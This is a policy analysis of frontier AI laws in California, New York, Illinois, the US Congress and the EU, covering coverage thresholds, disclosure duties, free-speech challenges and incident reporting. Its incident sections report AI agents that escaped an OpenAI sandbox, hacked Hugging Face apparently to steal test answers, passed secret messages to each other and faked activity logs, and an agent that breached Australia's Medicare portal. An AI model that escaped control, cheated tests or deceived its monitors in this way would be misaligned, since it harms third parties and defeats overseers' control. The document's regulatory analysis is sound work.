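A revenue test mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed a threshold of $100 million for SB 53. Legislators raised it to $500 million to meet opponents' objections, according to a later analysis by the same committee. Revenue is a familiar accounting measure, and because the state laws count affiliates' revenue, a rich parent company cannot avoid the test by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

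Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A research company with no revenue could raise money from investors, spend $2 billion a year and train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In California, New York and Illinois it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so the main duties would not apply to it. It would also fail the FRONTIER Act's test for a large developer, which requires both revenue and spending. AB 1 would treat it as large if at least $100 million of its spending went on frontier research.

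Research spending is a closer guide than revenue to who is developing frontier models, because building one is expensive whether or not anyone buys it. The FRONTIER Act and AB 1 would bring back a spending test, which New York had just abandoned. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The amendments replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

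Spending is harder to audit than revenue because a company that sells advertising, cloud services and AI has to decide how much of an engineer's salary or a data centre's cost belongs to AI development. The FRONTIER Act counts spending attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it for tax. AB 1 counts only frontier research, a narrower category that is more open to dispute.

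The effect of any dollar threshold also changes as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, or about $69 million if the rental price halved. The original RAISE Act counted a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, so an identical model could have dropped out of the law because chips became cheaper.

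### Measured capability and number of users

If the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, the most direct approach is to test for those capabilities. Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold would cover a small distilled model that performed well on the test and exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless.

A developer learns its model's test results only after training, which is too late for any duty about how to train the model. There is also little agreement on which tests to use or what score is dangerous. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test its model badly, perhaps by giving it few tools or little time, because a low score exempts it from the law. An independent body would therefore have to run the tests that decide whether a model is covered, or at least be able to repeat them.

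The number of users measures how many people and businesses depend on a model. The EU's Digital Services Act applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold suits harms that grow with use, such as bias in a model that thousands of employers rely on, but it is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse, since one capable user may be enough to cause it. It also misses models that a company uses only internally, and nobody can reliably count the users of open-weight models, because people run them on their own machines.

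### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. This measure falls somewhere between compute and a test of dangerous abilities.

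Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight equally likely options. Lower is better.

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability, but a legislature could use the same measure, perplexity, to decide which models to cover. Perplexity would capture some improvements that compute misses, because a more efficient training method lowers it without requiring more compute. Such improvements have apparently been happening. Using OpenAI's published record of how well its base models predict the company's own code, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining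 loss* (2026) that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate prediction error to the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

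The worked example illustrates the last objection. Reinforcement learning may greatly improve the model's ability to write software or carry out a long task, while its ability to predict ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. A perplexity limit could therefore miss the stage that used two-thirds of the compute, and developers would have a reason to shift even more of their effort to that stage. Gaming is also a larger problem here than in a competition for the best score, because a developer trying to stay under a limit wants its model to look weak and can easily make it predict text badly.

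A model's perplexity also depends on the text used to test it, so a regulator would need a secret and regularly renewed collection that developers had not used in training. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison has to measure prediction per character or byte. Perplexity could be a useful second filter alongside compute, applied to the base model before reinforcement learning, but it would be weak as the only filter.

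### Regulating the company instead of the model

All tests of a model share the weakness that someone must apply them again to each new model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes regulating the company instead. The law would cover a company based on a characteristic such as its spending on AI research and development, and the duties would concern its conduct as a whole.

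A rule that applies to the company deals fairly well with several of the gaps above. A company that already owes the duties can do little to avoid them by distilling its model or splitting training into stages. The rule can also cover the company's security, internal experiments and research on new training methods, all of which can create risk before there is a finished model to measure.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, is an example of a test at this level. Besides a presence in California, a company would have to meet at least two of four conditions:

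- a market value above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of its value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in spending on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products.

The research company with no sales would qualify through its fundraising and spending. Allowing alternative conditions makes the test harder to avoid but also more complicated.

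Bommasani and colleagues are wary of tests based on the company, mainly generic ones such as headcount. These can miss a fairly small organisation that builds an influential model, as DeepSeek did in China, and can cover an established manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. A test based on spending on frontier AI avoids the second problem but only partly avoids the first, because it would still miss a small company that cheaply distils someone else's model into something dangerous.

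A company test also does not settle which models the company must assess. A large developer may have hundreds, most of them small and harmless, and requiring a full risk assessment of each would waste work. SB 53 uses compute to identify the models and revenue to identify the companies with the heaviest duties. That combination makes sense, though I expect spending would identify those companies better than revenue does.

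### How many models will cross the lines

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models currently exceed 10²⁶ operations and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts model counts for both main thresholds, with 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (90% confidence intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

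These are counts of models, and one company may release several in a year, so the number of companies will be much smaller. The forecasts also depend on developers continuing to spend more on training. If more of the improvement came from better methods instead, fewer models would cross the thresholds, even though the models would be just as capable.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady and matches the California Legislature's stated wish to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. However, as under the British definition of a frontier model, a model could drop out of coverage while still able to help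 someone make a weapon. A developer would also need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret.

### Who can change the thresholds

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York's new AI office will also recommend updates in its annual reports, starting in 2028.

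Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. This limit fits badly with the bill's instructions that the Under Secretary aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and take account of improvements in algorithms. Those improvements may make smaller models dangerous, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

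The EU has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate an individual model below 10²⁵ based on criteria that include its size, training data, test results and reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold does not capture. The Commission could use designation to cover a dangerous distilled model, but it would first have to find out about the model.

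Flexible rules make it harder for a company to know its duties in advance. The FRONTIER Act therefore delays any new threshold for at least 180 days and applies it only to later obligations. A legislature could give similar notice when it lowers a general threshold, but allow faster designation of the occasional small model that tests show to be dangerous.

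## What developers must disclose, and to whom

Disclosure is the main duty in the American frontier laws and a large part of the European law. Developers owe different documents to different readers because each uses the information differently. The public can compare products and complain, regulators can investigate, and companies building on a model need to know its limits.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
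|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | The public | Published as a standing document |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | The public | At or before a model's release |
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
| Technical documentation (EU) | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | On request |
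| Safety and security report (EU Code of Practice) | The AI Office | Around the time the model goes on the EU market |
| Summary of training data (EU) | The public | When the model goes on the EU market |
| Downstream documentation (EU) | Companies building on the model | While the model is on offer |

### The published framework and transparency report

The California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company:

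- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- applies safeguards based on the results;
- reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
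- manages the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight;
- draws on national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
- decides when to update the framework;
- makes sure that its staff carry all of this out.

SB 53 specifies which subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide how to handle each one. For example, a developer must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside assessment.

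The framework also covers only catastrophic risk. As in New York, that means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 counts such an incident only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore doesn't have to address harms such as biased hiring tools.

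Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change publicly a few weeks later.

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all of this in its system card, the report that most developers already publish with a new model.

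New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements (Sokhansanj and Arnold, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, 2026). The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to securities law, under which companies disclose their risks and investors decide for themselves. The documents are comparable, but people who read a developer's safety framework are less able to protect themselves than investors are. An investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to invest, while someone who dislikes a safety framework can refuse to use the developer's model and still be hurt by a person who does use it. Readers of a framework mostly protect themselves by persuading someone with more power to act, such as the attorney general, a large customer or a legislator.

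### What regulators receive in confidence

A company can use a model in its own research before it publishes a transparency report about it. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

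This duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that assesses its internal models less often has less to send. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries. The office, an emergency agency, may also have few people who can tell a thorough assessment from a poor one.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including model evaluation, documented adversarial testing and risk assessment. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) matches these articles to the parts of the Code of Practice that providers can use to comply with them.

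The Code calls for signatories with systemic-risk models to produce a safety framework, much like California's, and a report on each model. In the report, the provider describes the model, the risks it identified, how it analysed and reduced them, and what outside evaluators found. The provider must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and name the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe because the model cannot carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If the company later gives the model better tools, the AI Office can ask whether that argument still holds.

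Signatories also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave, as Chan notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The regulator can then compare that description with what the model actually does. The public sees less than it would in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their framework and reports, and only where publication would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

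### Training data and documentation for other companies

Article 53 also requires the provider to publish a summary of a model's training data, using the AI Office's template. Among other things, the summary lists the top 10% of the web domains the provider scraped, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper can look for its site on the list, but a small blog will probably not appear.

A company building on the model receives separate documentation of what the model can and cannot do, which uses the provider permits, and how to connect it to other software. In the British government's hypothetical case, Quantum Talent Technologies would consult this documentation before using a model to rank job applicants.

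Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the technical and downstream documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the data summary. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), to qualify for the exemption a provider must let people use and modify the model freely and publish information about its architecture and use, so posting the weights online is not enough.

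California has its own training-data law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics. Those quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, include whether the datasets contain personal information, when the developer first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law is broader than the frontier laws because it has no threshold for company size, but a court challenge to it may determine what other disclosure laws, including the frontier laws, can require.

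### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document, without seeking permission, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions, but an ordinary reader cannot check the developer's explanation.

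The EU has less need for redaction because most of the sensitive material goes to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential. The Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

California also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they followed their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

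The exception covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework but honestly and reasonably believes it has complied may have a defence to the charge of making a false statement, but failing to comply with the framework is still a separate violation. A vague framework helps the company against both charges, because it makes a breach harder to prove and a mistaken reading easier to defend as reasonable.

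### Turning a vague commitment into a checkable one

OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high risk in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without the safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

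OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. A lawyer at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

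The commitment, in paraphrase, was roughly this:

> Models with high cybersecurity risk need safeguards against misaligned behaviour before deployment.

A version that an outsider could check might read as follows, with invented numbers and placeholder names:

> Before we release a model rated High for cybersecurity, we will put safeguards A, B and C in place. We may leave them out only if the model completes fewer than 20% of the tasks in Test T, version 3. We will run the test five times, with the same tools and at least the same computing budget that customers can use, and count the highest score. On the day of release we will publish all five scores, the test settings and a list of the safeguards in place. If we cannot complete the test, the safeguards apply.

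The new version states that the cybersecurity rating alone triggers the safeguards, with an exception for low autonomy defined by a numerical threshold. Its last sentence matters most for the dispute because it settles what happens when the company cannot measure autonomy properly. Anyone could check in the release report whether the best score was below 20%. If the test were public, an outsider could also rerun it on the released model. Confirming that the safeguards worked inside the company's systems would still require an independent evaluator with access.

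Precise commitments go out of date sooner than vague ones. A test named in a commitment might become too easy, or models might learn to recognise it. Under SB 53, a company could replace the test by publishing the change and its reasons, which is still better than reinterpreting the old wording after a model's release.

A legislature could require every safety commitment to state what triggers it, what the company will then do, by when, and what evidence it will publish. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but few will provide this detail voluntarily. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

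### Evidence on whether disclosure works

The OpenAI case is modest evidence that publication helps. Because OpenAI had published both a framework and a release report, the Midas Project could compare them and make a specific accusation within about a week. But OpenAI denied it, and the public documents were not enough to settle which side was right.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why disclosure laws often achieve less than their supporters hope. It describes three fallacies, each a gap between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it does in practice.

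A disclosure law may not require the information needed to achieve its goal. For example, an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained a model on one of her drawings needs to be able to search the training data for it. AB 2013 only entitles her to a general description of the data, such as its sources and whether it contains copyrighted work. Shen and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from access to the data, which could mean searching for one item, seeing a sample or seeing everything.

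The second gap is that outsiders often cannot verify what companies must disclose. A model can learn from a document without reproducing it, so questioning the model will not reliably reveal what was in the data, and it cannot reveal whether someone consented to the use of their personal information. Often only an insider or a data supplier will know that a summary is wrong.

The third gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. Developers and the public may act exactly as before even if a summary is accurate. Shen and colleagues write about training data, and they argue from nutrition labels and earlier research on mandatory disclosure, but the first two gaps carry over easily to safety frameworks. For instance, a description of how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release will not tell a legislature whether it is.

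The third gap is not inevitable. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court, in a November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure, credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7% to 8% when companies had to report their own emissions. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so readers can see whether a company is improving. Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit, so it is harder to reward a company for reducing it.

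Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for signs of the EU's law on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They collected the public models, datasets and applications created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They searched more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages describing each item), a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Two people classified every match by hand and agreed on 96%.

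Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. About four-fifths of those contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, usually about who had to comply, with little on how. Some owners passed responsibility to their users. One argued that a model fell outside the Act because its training compute was too low, relying on a figure that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users alleged violations in 15 of the 41 relevant discussions, but a single user had started ten of those 15, and other people reported some of the ten as spam.

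These numbers do not measure compliance. A model card can contain everything the law requires without naming the law, many of the models are too small or specialised to count as general-purpose, and the documentation that frontier developers give the AI Office does not appear on Hugging Face. The study is more useful as a warning about extending disclosure duties to thousands of small publishers without giving them a standard form.

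There is less evidence about the frontier developers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standardised external audits existed. It also noted that these frameworks typically do not set numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

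### Secrets, attackers and paperwork

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI, which is challenging AB 2013 in court, says that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which suggests how little a company may feel obliged to reveal. Summaries this general are unlikely to help competitors much, but they are also of little use to anyone else.

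Disclosing different amounts of detail to different audiences partly solves this. A regulator can examine the detailed list in confidence while the public sees only the categories. The regulator must then protect the list from theft and employ staff who can understand it.

Attackers pose a more serious problem, because a published account of a safeguard may help them get around it. Developers can usually publish their findings without the details an attacker would need. For example, a company can report that outside experts spent 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from a model and succeeded twice, but keep the successful prompts confidential. SB 53's redaction rules allow this, although a company could also use them to hide an embarrassing result. The law gives some protection against that by requiring companies to keep the unredacted version for five years.

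Other critics think the laws require too little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", when managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. This slightly understates SB 53, which also requires large developers to summarise the results of their assessments and comply with their own frameworks. But the criticism is right that these duties are inadequate, because a company can meet this part of the law by publishing a weak framework and following it.

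OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but said in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, that the law should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) thought that stricter rules might also help the company keep its lead over competitors. In September, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the hack (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Investigators can subpoena records that no company would put on its website, so the published documents may be more useful to them as a starting point than to the public.

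### The free-speech challenge in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can rely on it too. A law that compels a company to publish information about its products is therefore open to challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts may apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
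- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a Supreme Court case, applies to some commercial disclosures. The information must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not too burdensome to provide. Most disclosure laws pass.

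Courts have recently become less willing to apply the most lenient test. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law requiring social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments were confidential, so a court may block a disclosure requirement even when only the government receives the document.

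xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. Besides its free-speech claim, it argued that the law was too vague and that forced disclosure of trade secrets violated the Fifth Amendment, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, discusses. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because they help people to compare models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, when one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. It had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force.

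A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low". Even if xAI won, the Ninth Circuit's ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there might find it persuasive.

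The same court's climate ruling on 9 November gives a better idea of how SB 53 might fare. A divided panel held that California could probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they use, because these were facts about the company that mattered to investors. It held that the state probably could not require reports on emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain or on its climate-related financial risks. The majority thought the risk reports called for subjective judgements on a contested policy question. WilmerHale notes that the ruling is preliminary and further appeals are likely.

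By that reasoning, requirements to disclose a model's release date, supported languages and test scores look fairly safe from challenge. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge, because experts disagree about how to predict such risks and the state has defined the category. California could answer that the assessments concern the developer's own product, use thresholds the developer chose, and do not require anyone to agree that AI is dangerous. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies, and California could defend the frameworks partly on that ground. That argument is weaker for a company that had no policy until SB 53 required it to write one.

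Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law could require a developer to publish which tests it ran, the scores, who ran them and which safeguards were active, without asking it to declare whether the overall risk is acceptable. These facts would also be easier to check. Legislators who still want the developer's overall judgement could require it in a separate section and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that section down. In the climate case, the lower court still has to decide whether the emissions rules that passed can survive without the one that failed.

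## Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

Safety frameworks and transparency reports mostly describe a developer's plans and what it found before release. An incident report notifies an authority that something has gone wrong, possibly with a model that nobody outside the company has used. Companies have reasons to keep such events quiet, so legislatures have required companies to report them. Legislatures have to decide which events count, when the reporting deadline starts to run, who receives the report and how much of it becomes public.

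### What counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

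*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident, and that every category except deception requires actual harm. The definition therefore leaves out most near misses. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, for example, the developer would owe no report until someone was injured or killed. The definition does cover events inside a company, because it applies whether or not the developer has released the model.

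Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A single death is enough, which is far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

The two pending American bills would cover more. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-lawyer, reads the federal FRONTIER Act as requiring developers to report any loss of control of a model, unauthorised access to weights or deception of the developer, even if no harm follows. California's AB 1 would add loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk to one death or serious injury, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic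 Risk?* (2026).

### Deadlines and the start of the clock

| Law or bill | First report due | If life is in imminent danger | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after a determination that an incident has occurred | 24 hours | The state's new AI office |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Without undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | No separate deadline | The European Commission's AI Office |
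| California AB 1 (bill) | 24 hours | One hour | State government |

The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. In California and New York, the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

The Code of Practice gives a provider two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved.

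When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York gives three days, but they run from "a determination", according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Suppose a developer learns on 10 March that its model has broken into another company's network, and its lawyers conclude on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident. If 10 March counts as the date of discovery, the California report is due on 25 March and the New York report on 23 March, only two days earlier. The developer could delay the New York deadline further by taking longer to decide.

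New York could prevent this by requiring companies to determine promptly whether an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking authority that may let officials impose this requirement. A legislature drafting a new law could instead start the reporting period when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

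A short deadline also means the first report will contain little. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher of information on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for New York. Developers in both states may file an amended report when they learn more, but do not have to.

The EU's Code requires a more detailed account, including the chain of events, the model's role, who was harmed and the root cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that updates follow every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, with a final report within 60 days after that. Similarly, under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, important organisations such as energy companies send an early warning within 24 hours, a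 fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Reporting in stages lets an authority act early without expecting engineers to explain a failure while they are still trying to stop it.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In summer 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step supervision. They broke out, reached the internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

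The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. METR found that agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced the breach on 16 July, attributing it to an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside METR's report, gave a fuller account. OpenAI had let outside researchers investigate but limited them to an 18-day period, and the researchers agreed not to examine how effectively the company had responded. A company that discloses an incident voluntarily can also limit what outsiders investigate.

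### Whether OpenAI had to report the hack

Nobody reported a death or injury from the hack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's deception category could apply, and only if all of its conditions are met.

The legal test requires that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena considered this in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about the faked logs makes deception much easier to argue.

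The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. SB 53 excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which overstates the exclusion.

The hardest condition to meet is that the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as possible sources of catastrophe. But the potential harm must also be catastrophic in scale, and Arnold and Llerena consider this incident far below that scale.

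Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1's sponsor, still says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met it. "Unclear" seems more accurate, because Snow spoke sixteen days before METR published its findings about the logs, and a court could disagree with his office's reading if the attorney general sued. OpenAI had a defensible reason not to report, but a cautious company would have reported anyway.

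The answers under the other measures are:

- **New York and Illinois.** Neither law was in force, so no report was due. Their shared definition would leave the same doubt about a similar incident in 2027.
- **The EU.** A report was probably due under the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, at least for any model involved that was already on the EU market. The position of the unreleased model is less certain. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents.
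- **The FRONTIER Act.** On the LessWrong post's reading, the agents' escape alone would require a report, even if they had never reached Hugging Face.
- **AB 1.** The sponsor intends the bill to cover this incident, with a report due within 24 hours.

### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia now plans an AI safety regulator with binding rules for frontier developers, according to a headline in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), from the trade publication Chip Dispatch.

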